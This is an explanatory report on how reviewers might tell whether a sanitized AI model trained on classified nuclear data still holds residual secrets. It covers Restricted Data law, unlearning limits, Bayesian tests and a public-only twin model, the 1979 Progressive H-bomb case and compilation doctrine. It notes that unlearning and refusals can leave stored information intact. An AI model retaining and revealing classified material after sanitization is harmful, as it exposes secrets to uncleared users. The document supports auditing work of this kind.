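# Telling Residual Classified Knowledge from Publicly Derivable Knowledge in Nuclear-Trained AI Models

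## Restricted Data, classified training and the reviewer's question

The United States government keeps much information about nuclear weapons secret, and its weapons laboratories have begun to build artificial intelligence models on their own data. A language model can repeat parts of the documents it trained on or answer questions from them, so developers would have to treat a model trained on classified documents before releasing it. A sanitized model is one that developers have treated so that it should no longer hold the classified data it trained on.

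Strong models trained only on public text also answer many nuclear questions well, because much of nuclear physics, engineering and history is public. So when a sanitized model does well on nuclear questions, a reviewer has two possible explanations. One is residual classified knowledge, meaning what the model can do or say only because it once trained on classified data. The other is publicly derivable knowledge, meaning what a model can recall from public text or work out from it.

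### Two kinds of secrecy

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it when it rewrote the Act in 1954. The definition is now at section 2014(y) of title 42 of the U.S. Code. As reproduced in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982), it covers any data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, about how to produce special nuclear material (roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium), and about generating energy from that material. The definition in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* adds the only exception, data that the government has declassified or removed from the category under section 142 of the Act.

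The definition of Restricted Data depends only on subject matter, not on who produced the data, where, or whether an official has looked at it. Restricted Data is therefore classified from the moment it exists, a doctrine people call "born secret." In practice, though, the Energy Department leaves some research on new ways of producing nuclear material unclassified until it shows practical promise. No court has settled whether the doctrine is constitutional. The closest case, the government's 1979 suit against *The Progressive* magazine, ended without a final ruling.

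Ordinary secrets work the other way round. National security information is classified only if an official classifies it under an executive order. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009 and whose text the White House published, set four conditions, all of which had to hold:

- an official with "original classification authority" classifies the information;
- the government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced;
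- the information falls in one of the order's listed categories;
- the official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

Now suppose a private company's model, trained on nothing but public text, works out a sensitive fact by itself. If the fact concerns military plans, it will normally fail at least the first two conditions, since no official has acted and the government neither made nor holds the model's output. If the fact concerns weapon design, the born-secret doctrine would on its face make it Restricted Data anyway, though no secret document ever came near the model. This is awkward for a reviewer. Showing that an answer is Restricted Data does not show that it came from classified training, because the legal category takes no account of origin. (What either finding means for the legal status of the model's own weights is a separate matter,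 and belongs with the decision on release.)

### Why a model's developers cannot just delete the file

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next word of a text. During training, software shows the model a passage, measures how far its predictions were from the actual words, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of passages. Only the weights remain at the end. They contain no copy of the passages, and no index links a passage to the weights it changed.

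A toy example shows why this makes deletion hard. Suppose a model has three weights, 1, 4 and 3, and answers a question by adding up the weights the question switches on. Question A switches on the first two, so its answer is 5. Question B switches on the last two, so its answer is 7. If 5 is the secret, no single weight contains it, and setting the two weights behind it to zero changes the answer to B to 3, which is wrong. Weights of 2, 3 and 4 would have given the same two answers, so nobody could tell from the weights what the model had learned.

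In a toy model this small, a careful person could change only the first weight, which spoils the answer to A and leaves the answer to B unchanged. This works because there are only two questions and the person knows both. Real models have billions of weights, each of which affects the answers to many questions, and no developer has a list of every phrasing, language and indirect approach that might draw on the secret.

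Removing a document from the training set does not change a model that has already trained on it. The sure remedy is to go back to a version from before the classified data and train again without it, but this also loses whatever the classified training was for. A developer who wants to release a sanitized model, rather than the untouched original, presumably wants to keep some of that benefit. The difficulty for the reviewer is that some of what the developer hopes to keep may itself be residual classified knowledge. The remedies that take less computation are unlearning, which is further training that pushes the model away from the unwanted answers, and adding refusals or filters. These can leave the stored information largely intact.

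Letting a model use a classified document is different from training the model on it. In retrieval, software fetches a document in response to a user's question and gives it to the model for that exchange only, leaving the weights unchanged. Access rules still apply, so analysts can retrieve only what their job allows, as Brian Raymond, chief executive of the data company Unstructured, points out in The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* Weights have no such rules, so anyone who can query the model can query everything it was trained on. The distinction matters for the public record because most news about AI and classified data concerns use, not training.

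### What is publicly known about classified training

The project closest to the reviewer's problem is Chandler, a prototype model shared by the three weapons laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore announced it in December 2025 in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*. They built it by federated learning, in which each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data. At the end of each pass, the software collects and averages the three sets of weights, then sends the result back for the next pass. The data stay at each laboratory, but the weights that leave it contain what the model learned from them. The laboratories signed a memorandum of understanding to cover the transfers.

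Max Carlson of Sandia said in his slides *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (2026) that the motive was to "share the model without sharing the data". This is attractive only to the extent that the weights carry useful information out of the data, which would also worry a reviewer. Sandia's account ends with the hope that further research will keep the model from memorizing or replicating the shared data while still letting it understand them. Whether anyone can cleanly separate that understanding from memorization or replication is an open question.

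The reported trials did not use classified data. According to *From Pilots to Production* (2026), a paper that describes the work, the teams took Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, which Meta lets anyone download, and continued training them on scientific papers from the arXiv preprint server. They chose papers that appeared after Llama 3's original training data ended and split them evenly among the three sites.

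The same paper reports that the laboratories moved the workflow to larger classified machines, including Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer, and used it to train models on "proprietary data" spread across the three sites. Proprietary data need not be classified, and a classified computer can process unclassified files. Still, Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* describes the aim as foundation models for the laboratories' "ND" applications (presumably nuclear deterrence). Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA programme that funded the work, said the agency would in future need "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". It seems plausible that the laboratories had trained models on classified data by late 2026, but the public record neither confirms this nor rules it out.

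In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review*, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of the model would be trained on the data inside an accredited data centre, the department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would get access only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department meant to begin with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images, and no classified training had happened under the plan when the report came out. The classified data (surveillance reports and battlefield assessments) would mostly be national security information, not Restricted Data.

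Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, objected to the plan on grounds that apply even if no model is released publicly. According to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, he warned that a model could reveal a sensitive detail, such as an agent's name, to people inside the military who lack the clearance for it. The reviewer's question arises on a smaller scale whenever a model moves from a more restricted group of users to a less restricted one.

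In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, built with Amazon Web Services, for information classified as Secret/Restricted Data. It was the first cloud to receive the agency's enterprise-wide authorization for such data, and it is to host NNSA's first work under the Genesis Mission, a national AI-for-science programme launched by presidential order in November 2025. The announcement covers product development, simulation and data analytics, but does not say that anyone has trained a model there. The evidence shows only that the service makes such training easier.

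Commercial models already run on classified computers. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, described one case in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (War on the Rocks, September 2026). An industry team spent most of a year loading its model onto a classified machine at Los Alamos, and laboratory engineers then used a commercial frontier model to help design a test vehicle that carries no warhead. Williams also wrote that Genesis will draw on the government's classified datasets, but he did not write that anyone had trained the commercial model on them. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon also uses several companies' models on its classified systems, but her report is about deployment rather than training.

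News since the start of October 2026 has changed this little. A Pentagon memo of 5 October orders a trial of AI tools that help officials classify and declassify documents (ExecutiveGov, *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*). On 1 December, Help Net Security's *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries* (2026) reported a commercial platform on which agencies can train models inside classified and air-gapped networks, but it names no agency that has used the platform to train a model on secrets.

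No public proposal to release a classified-trained model, sanitized or not, has come to light. The central case here is therefore hypothetical, though classified discussions of it could well be under way. The components it would require are mostly in place: a public base model, a working method for training across the laboratories, and machines authorized to run that training.

### Four routes to a correct answer

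Suppose a reviewer someday asks a sanitized model a question and gets a correct answer. The model could have reached that answer in four ways, which are best shown with a non-nuclear example.

Suppose a supermarket chain has secretly decided to build its next warehouse in a town called Harwick. Someone trains a model on the chain's internal memos and then sanitizes the model. A reviewer asks where the next warehouse will be, and the model answers "Harwick". The answer alone doesn't show which of four explanations is right. The sanitizing may have failed, leaving the memo in the model. The model may be recalling public text, because a local newspaper once printed the planning application. It may have reasoned from public text, since the chain's shops are on any map, its lorries need a motorway, its recent job advertisements cluster in one county, and Harwick is the only town that fits. Or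 it may have guessed correctly among four plausible towns.

Asking the model to explain its answer is of limited help. A model that retained the memo can still give the argument about motorways, because the argument is sound and easy to construct once the answer is known. Models generate explanations the same way they generate any other text, so an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A wrong answer or a refusal is also inconclusive, because developers may have trained the model to avoid the topic without removing all traces of the memo.

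An answer can also come by both routes. Suppose public rumour names four towns, and the memo's traces in the model only make it favour the right one. Every fact in the answer is then public, and only the choice of town came from the secret memo.

What the reviewer can do is ask how much a correct answer should shift an opinion. The rule for this is simple: the odds that the model retained the memo, after a correct answer, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

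P(correct, if it retained the memo) ÷ P(correct, if it did not).

Suppose, for illustration, that a model that retained the memo answers correctly 95% of the time, a model without it answers correctly 70% of the time from public sources and luck, and the reviewer begins at even odds. The ratio of the two rates is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36, so a correct answer raises the probability of retention from 50% to only 58%. Now suppose the question asks for the chain's internal code name for the project, an arbitrary fact that can't be deduced from other facts. If a model without the memo would guess it once in 10,000 tries, the ratio is 9,500, and a single correct answer is close to proof of retention, provided that the name never appeared in public.

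More questions of the first sort help less than they seem to. If the questions were independent and each correct answer multiplied the odds by 1.36, ten correct answers out of ten would multiply them by about 21 and raise the reviewer's probability above 95%. But the 70% was a guess about how well a model can do from public sources. If the true figure is 90%, the same ten answers multiply the odds by about 1.7, and the reviewer's probability reaches only 63%. An error in that figure affects every question, so a longer test does not correct it. A reviewer has to measure the figure, which is the reason for building a public-only twin, a model as similar as possible to the one under review but never trained on the classified data.

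## The Progressive hydrogen bomb case, 1979

In 1979 the U.S. Department of Energy went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a left-leaning monthly published in Madison, Wisconsin, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer who had never held a security clearance for weapons work. The department said parts of the article were Restricted Data, while Morland and his editors said the material was already public. The court had to decide how much of a nuclear secret a person could learn without classified access.

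Under the government's reading of the law, it did not matter whether Morland had ever seen a secret document. The judge still had to consider what information was already public, because the harm the government predicted depended on it.

### How Morland wrote the article

In 1978 the magazine's editors asked Morland, a former Air Force captain who had taken a few science courses at university, to write about government secrecy. According to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), he spent six months reading, interviewing Energy Department officials, visiting weapons plants and museums, and studying the *Congressional Record*. The book's four authors, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, were not neutral, since Morland consulted two of them while he was writing and all four later filed affidavits against the government's position.

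Morland (2005) gave a fuller account at a law school symposium. In January 1978 he asked a physics seminar at the University of Alabama whether anybody knew the secret of the hydrogen bomb, and a student from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which has a weapons component factory, answered in one sentence. He then read articles in two encyclopedias, one of them by Edward Teller, the physicist often called the father of the hydrogen bomb. He interviewed five well-known scientists, but he said none of them both knew the secret and wanted to help. The magazine gave him $500 for travel, and he took the unclassified tours of six of the seven component factories.

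In Los Alamos that November, Morland showed one of the encyclopedia drawings to a veteran of the Manhattan Project. The veteran remarked on something the drawing lacked, and Morland recalled that the rest then came to him "in a flash".

That episode complicates the claim that Morland worked from public sources. Anybody could read the encyclopedias in a library or join the tours, but the remark came from a man who had worked inside the programme. Someone who knows an answer can reveal part of it just by showing which guesses interest him. So the article is poor evidence of what public text yields by itself, and better evidence of how far public text took a determined amateur before somebody gave him a hint.

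### From the manuscript to the injunction

The Energy Department received the article from two sources. The editors sent drafts to several reviewers, and one of them, a graduate student, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the magazine not to print it and, when the editors refused, gave it to the department. The editors also delivered a copy on 27 February 1979, with a letter asking the department to check its technical accuracy.

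The department's director of classification, John Griffin, and an assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, concluded that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data. According to *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Sewell met the magazine's representatives on 2 March and offered to help rewrite the sensitive passages. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer said it would publish. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Robert Warren, a federal district judge in Milwaukee, issued a temporary restraining order. He had taken over the case after the judge in Madison disqualified himself.

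The government relied on two sections of the Atomic Energy Act. Section 2274 forbids anyone to communicate Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage, and section 2280 allows a court to stop a violation before it happens. James Goodale, who had been the *New York Times*'s chief lawyer when it won the right to print the Pentagon Papers in 1971, explained what was new about the case in *Born Classified* (Goodale, 1979). Under the born-secret theory, he wrote, the government did not have to show that anyone had leaked the information or taken it from official hands, only that it met the statutory definition and that the publisher had the required knowledge. On that theory, Morland's paragraphs had been classified since he typed them, and Griffin and Sewell had only recognised that status.

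Warren heard argument on 26 March. He offered the parties mediation before a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives, chaired by a lawyer or retired judge, and warned that he would issue an injunction if either side declined. They did not agree, and he issued a preliminary injunction, which stops an act until a trial can decide the dispute.

### What the judge found to be public

The government conceded that some of Morland's material was in the public domain. It heavily emphasized its claim that the article set out concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". It also argued that it could classify information that began in the public domain if someone drew it together and the result threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

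The government's most eminent scientific witness was Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate at Cornell. Bethe swore that the public literature did not express or reveal the concepts in the manuscript, and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew them. Given enough time, someone could check the first claim by searching the literature. Bethe could offer only a belief on the second, because it concerned what thousands of physicists in many countries had privately worked out. The public sources that the defence relied on included an article by Bethe.

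Warren gave his own conclusion on these matters in Finding 15, which makes three claims:

- the article contains concepts, vital to the bomb's operation, that are not in the public realm;
- scattered public sources had already disclosed some of the material, but the article was more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than any earlier publication;
- public information suggested several possible designs, and no public source correctly described the type that the United States uses.

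These statements concern what people had printed, not whether a physicist could have worked the material out. Most of the defence's scientists wrote about what people could deduce, so both sides could have been right.

The claim that the concepts were absent from the public realm is the most vulnerable to refutation, because a single overlooked document would disprove it. Warren also appears to have taken much of the finding's wording from the government. That May, the magazine printed affidavit excerpts in *The United States vs. The Progressive*. An excerpt from the government's side describes the article as a more "comprehensive, accurate, and detailed summary" than anything in the public literature. Finding 15 has the same sentence with "analysis" in place of "summary". Judges often adopt a party's language, and it isn't improper. But Warren was choosing between sworn opinions, and he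 did not commission a search of the literature.

The claim about gathering scattered items is the compilation argument, which has a longer history in classification law. Soifer, a law professor who worked on the case for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in the summer of 1979, recalls in *Born Classified, Born Free* that officials treated the underlinings in Morland's old college physics textbook as secret. The textbook's contents were public, so the argument could extend even to a reader's choice of which words to mark.

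The claim about several candidate designs implies that the secret is which design is correct, like which of the four towns is correct in the warehouse example. Picking out one design is of little use to a reader who can't tell whether it is right. Suppose public sources suggest four possibilities and an outsider argues for one of them. A sceptical reader might put the chance that he is right at 40%. If senior officials then swear in open court that he is essentially right, their testimony can raise the reader's estimate to near 100%.

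In April 1979, DeVolpi and colleagues wrote to Senator John Glenn that the government's public affidavits had confirmed Morland's account in a way that nobody could have deduced from open sources. The Energy Department responded by classifying the letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it.

Whether Morland had the secret depended on how precisely it was described. Bethe thought the manuscript contained a number of technical errors but got the essentials right. In a secret filing, the defence lawyer Earl Munson listed three concepts that he understood the government to be protecting. Griffin replied the next day with his own three. He accepted one of Munson's unchanged, merged the other two into a single broader concept, and added one that Munson had not thought secret. Morland thought the merged version was more accurate than what he had written because it was vaguer. He later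 decided that several of the ideas the government had tried to suppress were wrong. A loose enough description of a secret will match some wrong answers, so anyone comparing a derived answer with a classified one has to set the level of detail before making the comparison.

### Skill, time and the cost of a mistake

Warren came nearest to the question of derivation when he discussed Morland's abilities. He wrote that even if some of the information was public, the skill involved in writing the article deserved "due recognition". In his view, Morland had needed to tell relevant information from irrelevant, and to ask the right questions or make the right guesses.

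That is surely correct as a general point. A fact that one reader can derive from public sources may be out of reach for another, so "publicly derivable" is incomplete unless we say by whom. But the facts about Morland fit it poorly, because the less training he had, the easier the derivation looks. To argue that it was hard, the government needed him to be unusually gifted or persistent, or to have had help. There is some evidence of persistence and help, but the opinion doesn't discuss the remark in Los Alamos.

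Judge Warren's example of a gifted reader was G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who calculated the energy of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren took this to show that people with some knowledge, reasoning ability and "extraordinary perseverance" can acquire further knowledge without classified access, even though it may not be obvious to others. The example shows that such derivations happen, but its value to the government's case is less clear, because a foreign weapons programme that hires good physicists could do the same. Taylor was also a doubtful example of an outsider, because he had advised the wartime bomb project as part of the British mission.

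Warren's better argument was that the article might let a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster, by giving it a "ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, and that a country would need a large industry and many skilled scientists to build the bomb. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an apparently elementary step out of an equation, an omission nobody noticed for about a year. According to a government affidavit, the countries that already had hydrogen bombs had taken between two and nine years to develop them after their first fission explosions. On this view, a secret that can be derived can still be worth protecting, because deriving it takes time that an adversary may not have.

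His other evidence on difficulty was weaker. He noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb twenty-six years after the first American explosion. But by his own account, a country without one might lack the factories, the scientists or the wish to have it. The small number of countries with the bomb is therefore poor evidence of how many physicists understood the principle.

Finally, Warren weighed the two possible mistakes. If he wrongly ruled against the magazine he would infringe freedom of the press, which a later court could restore. If he wrongly ruled against the government, he wrote, it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". He called this the "disparity of risk". In symbols, it favours an injunction whenever

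p × N > (1 − p) × S,

where p is the probability that publication would do the feared harm, N is the cost of wrongly allowing it, and S is the cost of wrongly stopping it. Warren gave no numbers. If N were a thousand times S, an injunction would make sense at any p above about 0.1%. A judge who reasons this way will stop publication even if he thinks it very likely that the material is harmless or already known, so the injunction itself tells us almost nothing about whether the secret was derivable. Finding 15 has to stand on the evidence.

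### The defence's scientists

Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne physicists, filed an affidavit for the defence arguing that a physicist who read Teller's encyclopedia article carefully would quickly reach Morland's conclusion. He set out the reasoning in a second affidavit with a list of public references. The government had that one placed in the court's secret file, so the public could read his claim but not the reasoning behind it. Ray Kidder, who had once had extensive responsibility for weapon design at Livermore, also supported the defence, and much of his testimony went into the same file.

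Another defence witness, excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, said that a physicist would arrive at the ideas in the article "not within years, but within hours". Edward Cooperman and Roger Dittmann, physicists at California State University, Fullerton, and three physicists at other institutions signed affidavits similar to one another, but none of the five was legally free to read the article. The Justice Department had refused clearances to three of them before the hearing, and the other two had declined on principle to apply. So they could attest to what physicists generally knew, but not to whether Morland's text went beyond it.

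Some affidavits, apparently from the defence side, were more cautious. One acknowledged that a new presentation of assorted public material might contain aspects not yet in print, which is close to the government's argument about conjunction. Another said that the details that could not be deduced would not significantly affect national security, thereby conceding that some details could not be deduced.

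The defence also argued that the government's witnesses were poor judges of what outsiders could infer. According to one affidavit, people who work with classified information may find it hard to tell what somebody could deduce without it. According to another, scientists interested in weapon design mostly do classified work, so outsiders rarely even think about the problem, let alone write about it. If few outsiders look for an answer, the lack of a published one is only weak evidence that it is hard to find.

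Hindsight weakens the defence's estimates as well. An answer usually looks easier to someone who has already seen it, and several of the physicists who called the derivation simple had read the article or knew the classified answer. The Argonne group's first reaction to the draft, before any lawsuit, is more informative. The draft contained a couple of concepts that had not occurred to any of the four. DeVolpi and colleagues thought this meant little, since none of them had ever tried to solve the problem, and they judged that any competent physicist who tried would probably solve it.

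A few anecdotes suggest how hard the secret was to work out. Rathjens had for years challenged his graduate students to do it, and none had succeeded, though they were students of political science. Ralph Lapp, a Manhattan Project veteran who by Morland's count had published more words on the hydrogen bomb than anybody else, did not know the secret either. But the physicist Philip Morrison told Morland that a former weapons-laboratory director had once said Morrison could figure it out if he spent a year thinking about it. That is much longer than a few hours, but any government could easily employ a first-rate physicist for a year.

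The court could have tested the dispute by asking uncleared physicists who had not seen the article to work from the public references, then having cleared scientists compare their results with the article. The Livermore laboratory had done much the same for a simpler weapon in its Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s. Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this test for the article. The ACLU did ask for an independent panel of experts, and three of the Argonne physicists supported the request in an affidavit saying that the panel might well find the material deducible. Warren refused on the ground that a panel would only add to the opinions on both sides, and more opinions probably would not have settled the dispute.

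### Two reports on an open shelf

Within two months, new evidence cast doubt on Finding 15. In May 1979 Dimitri Rotow, a college dropout who had volunteered to help the ACLU, found a 1956 weapons progress report from Livermore on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. Officials had declassified it by mistake, and it had been available to the public for more than a year. A second Livermore report with a similar history also turned up.

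The discovery cast doubt on the government's affidavits. Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, had sworn that he had personally reviewed all the public literature on thermonuclear weapons and that the Restricted Data in Morland's article was not publicly available. At the time, any visitor to another weapons laboratory's library could read a Livermore report on the subject.

The government answered that the first report did not reveal the secret, and that a reader would need Morland's article as a guide to understand it. This argument has some merit, though Morland thought it a lawyer's ploy. He himself described the report as having no drawings or explanations, only cryptic references. Such references may mean a great deal to an informed reader and nothing to others, so a document can be public without its meaning being publicly understood.

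The second report was harder to dismiss because, according to Soifer, the Energy Department formally agreed that any "competent scientist" who read it would see the essence of the secret in Morland's article. If that is right, the claim that no public source contained the material was already false on the day Warren signed it.

Warren kept the injunction in place. In June he ruled that a mistaken declassification does not put a document in the public domain. That may be a sensible legal rule, since otherwise one clerk's error could end the government's power to protect a secret. But under this rule, a document that anyone could find may still not count as public. What a person or a model could have learned from a document depends on whether it was available, whatever its legal status.

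Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, reports that regulations since 1998 have allowed the Energy Department to reclassify newly generated information in a subject it once declassified, unless the information has spread widely in the public domain. It isn't obvious how that test would apply to information available only in a single copy on a shelf.

### Hansen's letter and the end of the case

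The lawsuit ended after the publication of a letter to Senator Charles Percy from Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in Mountain View, California. As a hobby, Hansen ran a contest in which people designed a hydrogen bomb from public information and submitted the design to the Energy Department for clearance. The first design that the department classified would win. Hansen used his reading and the contest entries to produce his own design, which he described in the letter partly to show how much an amateur could deduce. He had not seen Morland's description.

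The department classified the letter and obtained an order stopping the student newspaper in Berkeley from printing it. On 16 September another paper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published it. The government then dropped its case against *The Progressive*, saying that Hansen's letter had made the secret public.

Hansen, a second amateur, reached conclusions similar to Morland's, but not fully independently. He wrote in August, after months of press coverage, and Morland quotes a passage in which Hansen cites a newspaper report on the Livermore document from the open shelf. So the lawsuit had produced some of the public information that Hansen used. His letter shows what an enthusiast could assemble in the summer of 1979, which was more than he could have assembled the winter before.

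Federal officials suspected that the hydrogen bomb articles contained leaked secrets, not just information derived from public sources. In September 1979 newspapers reported a criminal inquiry into whether government scientists, including some at Argonne, had leaked them. One unnamed source said that officials had found significant similarities between Hansen's letter and the government's secret briefs. DeVolpi and Marsh, who held the necessary clearances, compared the two and could not find the similarities. A year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

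Like reviewers of an AI model's output, the officials had a text that resembled classified material and had to decide whether its author had seen such material or had reached the same content independently. Similarity alone could not settle this, because any two correct accounts of the same subject will resemble each other. A mistake that appeared in both texts, or an odd phrase in both that the subject didn't require, would have been much stronger evidence of access, but nothing on the public record suggests that investigators found either.

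The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the injunction, declare the case moot, and keep some of the suppressed legal documents secret permanently. The editors objected in The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* that this would deny them a ruling on the issues, which they did not get. Morland's article appeared unaltered in the November 1979 issue, and a full page of corrections followed a month later. DeVolpi and colleagues eventually gave the University of Chicago a copy of the complete unclassified file of the closed proceedings.

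### What the ruling is worth as precedent

In March 1979 Warren ruled for the government on several legal questions. He held that the Act's secrecy provisions were neither vague nor too broad as applied to the magazine, and that "communicates" in section 2274 includes printing in a magazine. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers, which were historical, from technical information about a current weapon, and compared publication to revealing troop movements in wartime. He also wrote that the harm would justify a preliminary injunction even without the statute.

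The federal trial judge's opinion can persuade other judges, but only a higher court can bind them. The Supreme Court refused to take up the defendants' request for faster action, with Justices White and Brennan dissenting. The appeals court in Chicago then heard argument in mid-September 1979, but the government withdrew before the court ruled.

The findings of fact carry even less weight. To get a preliminary injunction, the government needed to show a reasonable likelihood of success, so Warren never had to decide whether it had proved its case. He worked from written affidavits, and no lawyer cross-examined Bethe on his reading or asked Postol to reproduce his derivation in front of the judge. The court heard the most sensitive evidence in closed sessions. Morland and the editors could not attend because they had chosen not to seek clearances, which would have limited what they could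 publish. Their lawyers were not allowed to tell them what happened there. Morland was the one person who could have explained step by step how he had reached each idea, but he was absent while others debated whether anyone could have reached them.

The affidavits were also not independent of each other. One senior government official wrote that he had no scientific training and relied on the other affidavits for his opinion that publication would be dangerous. His affidavit therefore added no evidence to Bethe's about what was already public.

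The case still set a practical precedent. Anthony Lewis wrote in the *New York Times* that the six-month restraint would remain for other administrations and courts to use. DeVolpi and colleagues thought that Hansen's letter had let the government drop the case with its born-secret interpretation intact. Some observers expected the Supreme Court to strike down the doctrine if it ever heard such a case. The government avoided that risk by withdrawing, and the magazine lost its chance at a Supreme Court ruling.

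### The dispute over the case

The fullest criticism is in *Born Secret*. DeVolpi and colleagues wanted to keep classification and strengthen the protection of sensitive official data. They objected to extending secrecy to what private people deduce from public information, since a government cannot prevent others from making the same deduction. They also disagreed with the magazine's boast that it had the secret. In their view, Morland had concepts and some speculation but no confirmed numbers, and without official verification the material had almost no value to another country. The government supplied that verification by suing, and they thought it should have ignored the article instead.

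This argument is strong on the effects of the lawsuit but weaker on the claim that any competent physicist would have made the deduction, which is a claim nobody tested. Participants in the case wrote the book, and newspapers had for a time linked their laboratory to a leak inquiry, so they had reasons to want that claim to be true.

The lawyer Mary Cheh discussed the case in a 1980 article subtitled "Waking to the Dangers of Government Information Controls". Soifer thought the alleged secret "dubious at best" and accused Judge Warren of reviving a discredited First World War test that let officials punish speech for its tendency to cause harm. He was especially interested in Warren's position, since insiders told the judge that only insiders could assess the danger, and he had no way to check.

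Not every critic sympathised with the editors. The legal scholar Scot Powe, cited by Soifer, described the injunction as the result of a "successful courtship" that began when the magazine sent the department its manuscript. Morland lists the wish to provoke a test case among his reasons for going ahead. Because the article was designed to attract the classifiers' attention, it cannot be treated as typical of what writers produce from open sources.

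There is a case for the government's side even if Finding 15 is wrong. Before any official had acted, George Stanford, one of the four Argonne physicists, warned the editors that publication might remove some of the mystique and prompt research that would not otherwise have begun. Samuel Day, the managing editor, replied that mystique does not stop governments that have the industry and the desire. Stanford may be right about some countries and Day about others.

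Twenty-five years later, the Wisconsin Project's *Seminal Issues as Viewed through the Lens of The Progressive Case* argued that the problem was no longer to get information about the bomb out but to keep it in. It cited the news that Libya had bought a workable bomb design. A defender of Warren could say that a state would hardly pay for something its scientists could easily derive. A critic could answer that a finished design is much more detailed than the concepts in a magazine article, and that ordinary rules against leaking official documents already cover it. The purchase fits Warren's point about time better than his findings about what was public, because Libya may have been paying to skip work that it could have done, slowly, from sources it already had.

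## When unclassified pieces make a classified whole

When the government sued *The Progressive*, it argued that it could treat public facts as secret once a writer had brought them together. Officials had long made the same claim about routine material, such as inventories and lists of report titles, and professional classifiers disagreed about whether it made sense. The dispute matters here because a model trained only on public text can draw only on public items. If a collection of public items can never be secret, then nothing such a model writes can be secret unless the model adds something of its own.

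Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, thought much of the disagreement arose because people used the word "compilation" for two different things. He argued this in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a 1992 article that became a chapter of his handbook.

### The clerk and the expert

Quist used "compilation" to mean an orderly arrangement, in one document, of material that already existed in many places. In the simpler kind, the compiler only arranges the material. His examples include a table of road distances between all the cities in a state, taken from public maps, and an alphabetical directory made from an unsorted file of names and addresses. A clerk who knows nothing about the subject could produce either. Such compilations are useful, but they contain only what was already in the sources.

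The other kind of compilation requires a compiler who knows the subject. Quist's example is the *Handbook of Chemistry and Physics*, whose editors choose the values they consider reliable from a larger number of published ones. Review articles belong here too, since their authors may include every relevant result and then comment on which to trust. The compiler's judgment is information, and Quist treated it like any other. The document is classified if the added judgment is classified or becomes classified when combined with the existing material. If the compiler has added nothing, he thought the document should never be classified.

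He found support in two related areas of law. A combination of ordinary workshop practices is a trade secret only if someone used special insight in combining them, and most American appeals courts refuse copyright to a compilation that reflects only hard work in collecting facts. The parallels are suggestive, but those laws govern who may profit from information. Classification is supposed to prevent harm, and an unoriginal list could still be dangerous.

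### The keystone principle

Quist's main argument rests on a rule he found in several Energy Department classification guides, that officials must not divide classified information so that "all its components (including contextual information) are unclassified". He called this the keystone principle and compared it to cutting a secret photograph into a jigsaw puzzle. At least one piece has to stay secret, or anybody could put the picture back together. So if every piece really is unclassified, the picture they make cannot be a secret. The Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's predecessor, had said the same in a 1958 bulletin: "A compilation of unclassified information is unclassified."

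Officials are supposed to follow the principle, but they can fail to. Quist wrote that when a compilation seems to reveal a secret, somebody has probably misjudged one of the pieces, and the remedy is to classify that piece. To avoid such mistakes, a classifier should assume that any recipient of a document is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all related unclassified information.

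No person has read all of the public literature. A model trained on a large share of it comes closer than anyone does, even if it is a worse physicist. So if a public-only twin pieces together a classified fact, it may have found an old mistake by a classification official. Its success would also be evidence that the same answer from a sanitized model does not come from residual classified knowledge.

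Quist also argued that unclassified items can't become damaging when combined. Officials may classify information only if its release could be expected to do damage, so each unclassified item does zero damage, and zeros add up to zero. The argument assumes that the damage from two items together equals the sum of the damage from each, which the other side denies. Either half of a safe's combination is useless to a thief, but the two halves together open the safe. Quist could reply that one half should have been secret from the start, but that reply relies on the keystone principle, not the arithmetic.

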